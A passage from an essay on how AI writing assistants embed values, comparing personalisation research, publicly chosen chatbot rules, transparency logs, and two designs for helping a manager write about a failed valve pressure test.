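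Research on personalised style suggests that people rely more on a tool that fits them. When Zhang and colleagues matched suggestions to a sample of the writer's prose, writers' sense of ownership rose by 0.43 points and the AI's share of the text by five percentage points. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), basing the AI's help on participants' highlights also increased reliance, but their sense of ownership fell from 4.8 to 3.7. People might follow a tool that shared their values just as readily, and it would seldom challenge them.

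Rules chosen by a community at least have to withstand debate among its members, which Wikipedia's editors hold in public. But the valve firm is also a community, and its sales department might readily adopt a rule against the word "failed".

Public input would let more people help write the rules that apply to everyone. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The organisers left out statements that divided the participants, such as those about whether to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving these out is reasonable when writing shared rules, but it means the company still settles the questions on which people's values differ most.

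Published logs would let outsiders check which rules a tool applies. A monthly count of flagged phrases, broken down by language and dialect, could have exposed the warning about "landlord" before journalists found it. Companies would have to publish totals rather than the flagged sentences, which come from private messages. The logs would miss rewrites the tool made without flagging them, and everything it failed to flag. Outsiders need to run their own test messages to find those, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok.

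### The valve email under two designs

Suppose the tool responds to "leave that test out of the summary" with a question: "Who will rely on this summary, and for what?" The manager thinks about it and writes:

> The new valve failed one of its six pressure tests. The customer will use the summary to decide where to install it, so the summary should include the failure and say we're repeating the test on Thursday. Could you check with quality that Thursday is realistic?

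The question didn't mention the threat or the insult, but both have gone, because the manager no longer expects a fight with quality.

Now suppose the tool offers three drafts instead, each from a different moral viewpoint:

- Honesty: "The valve failed one of six pressure tests. Please include this in the summary, because the customer has a right to know before signing."
- Consequences: "The valve failed one of six pressure tests. Let's repeat it before Friday. A failure at the customer's plant would cost everyone more than a late signing."
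- Loyalty to colleagues: "Please show the summary to quality before it goes out. They have to stand behind it, and I don't want to put them in a difficult position."

The drafts save effort and raise considerations that the manager may have missed. The company has also made a moral choice by deciding which viewpoints to include. Had it included loyalty to the firm, for example, one draft might not have mentioned the test.

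The question gives the company less control over the answer, but it works only if the manager is willing to think. A manager set on closing the sale can easily ignore it. If a manager is in a hurry and clicks on the first draft, they will send an honest email without having decided to be honest.
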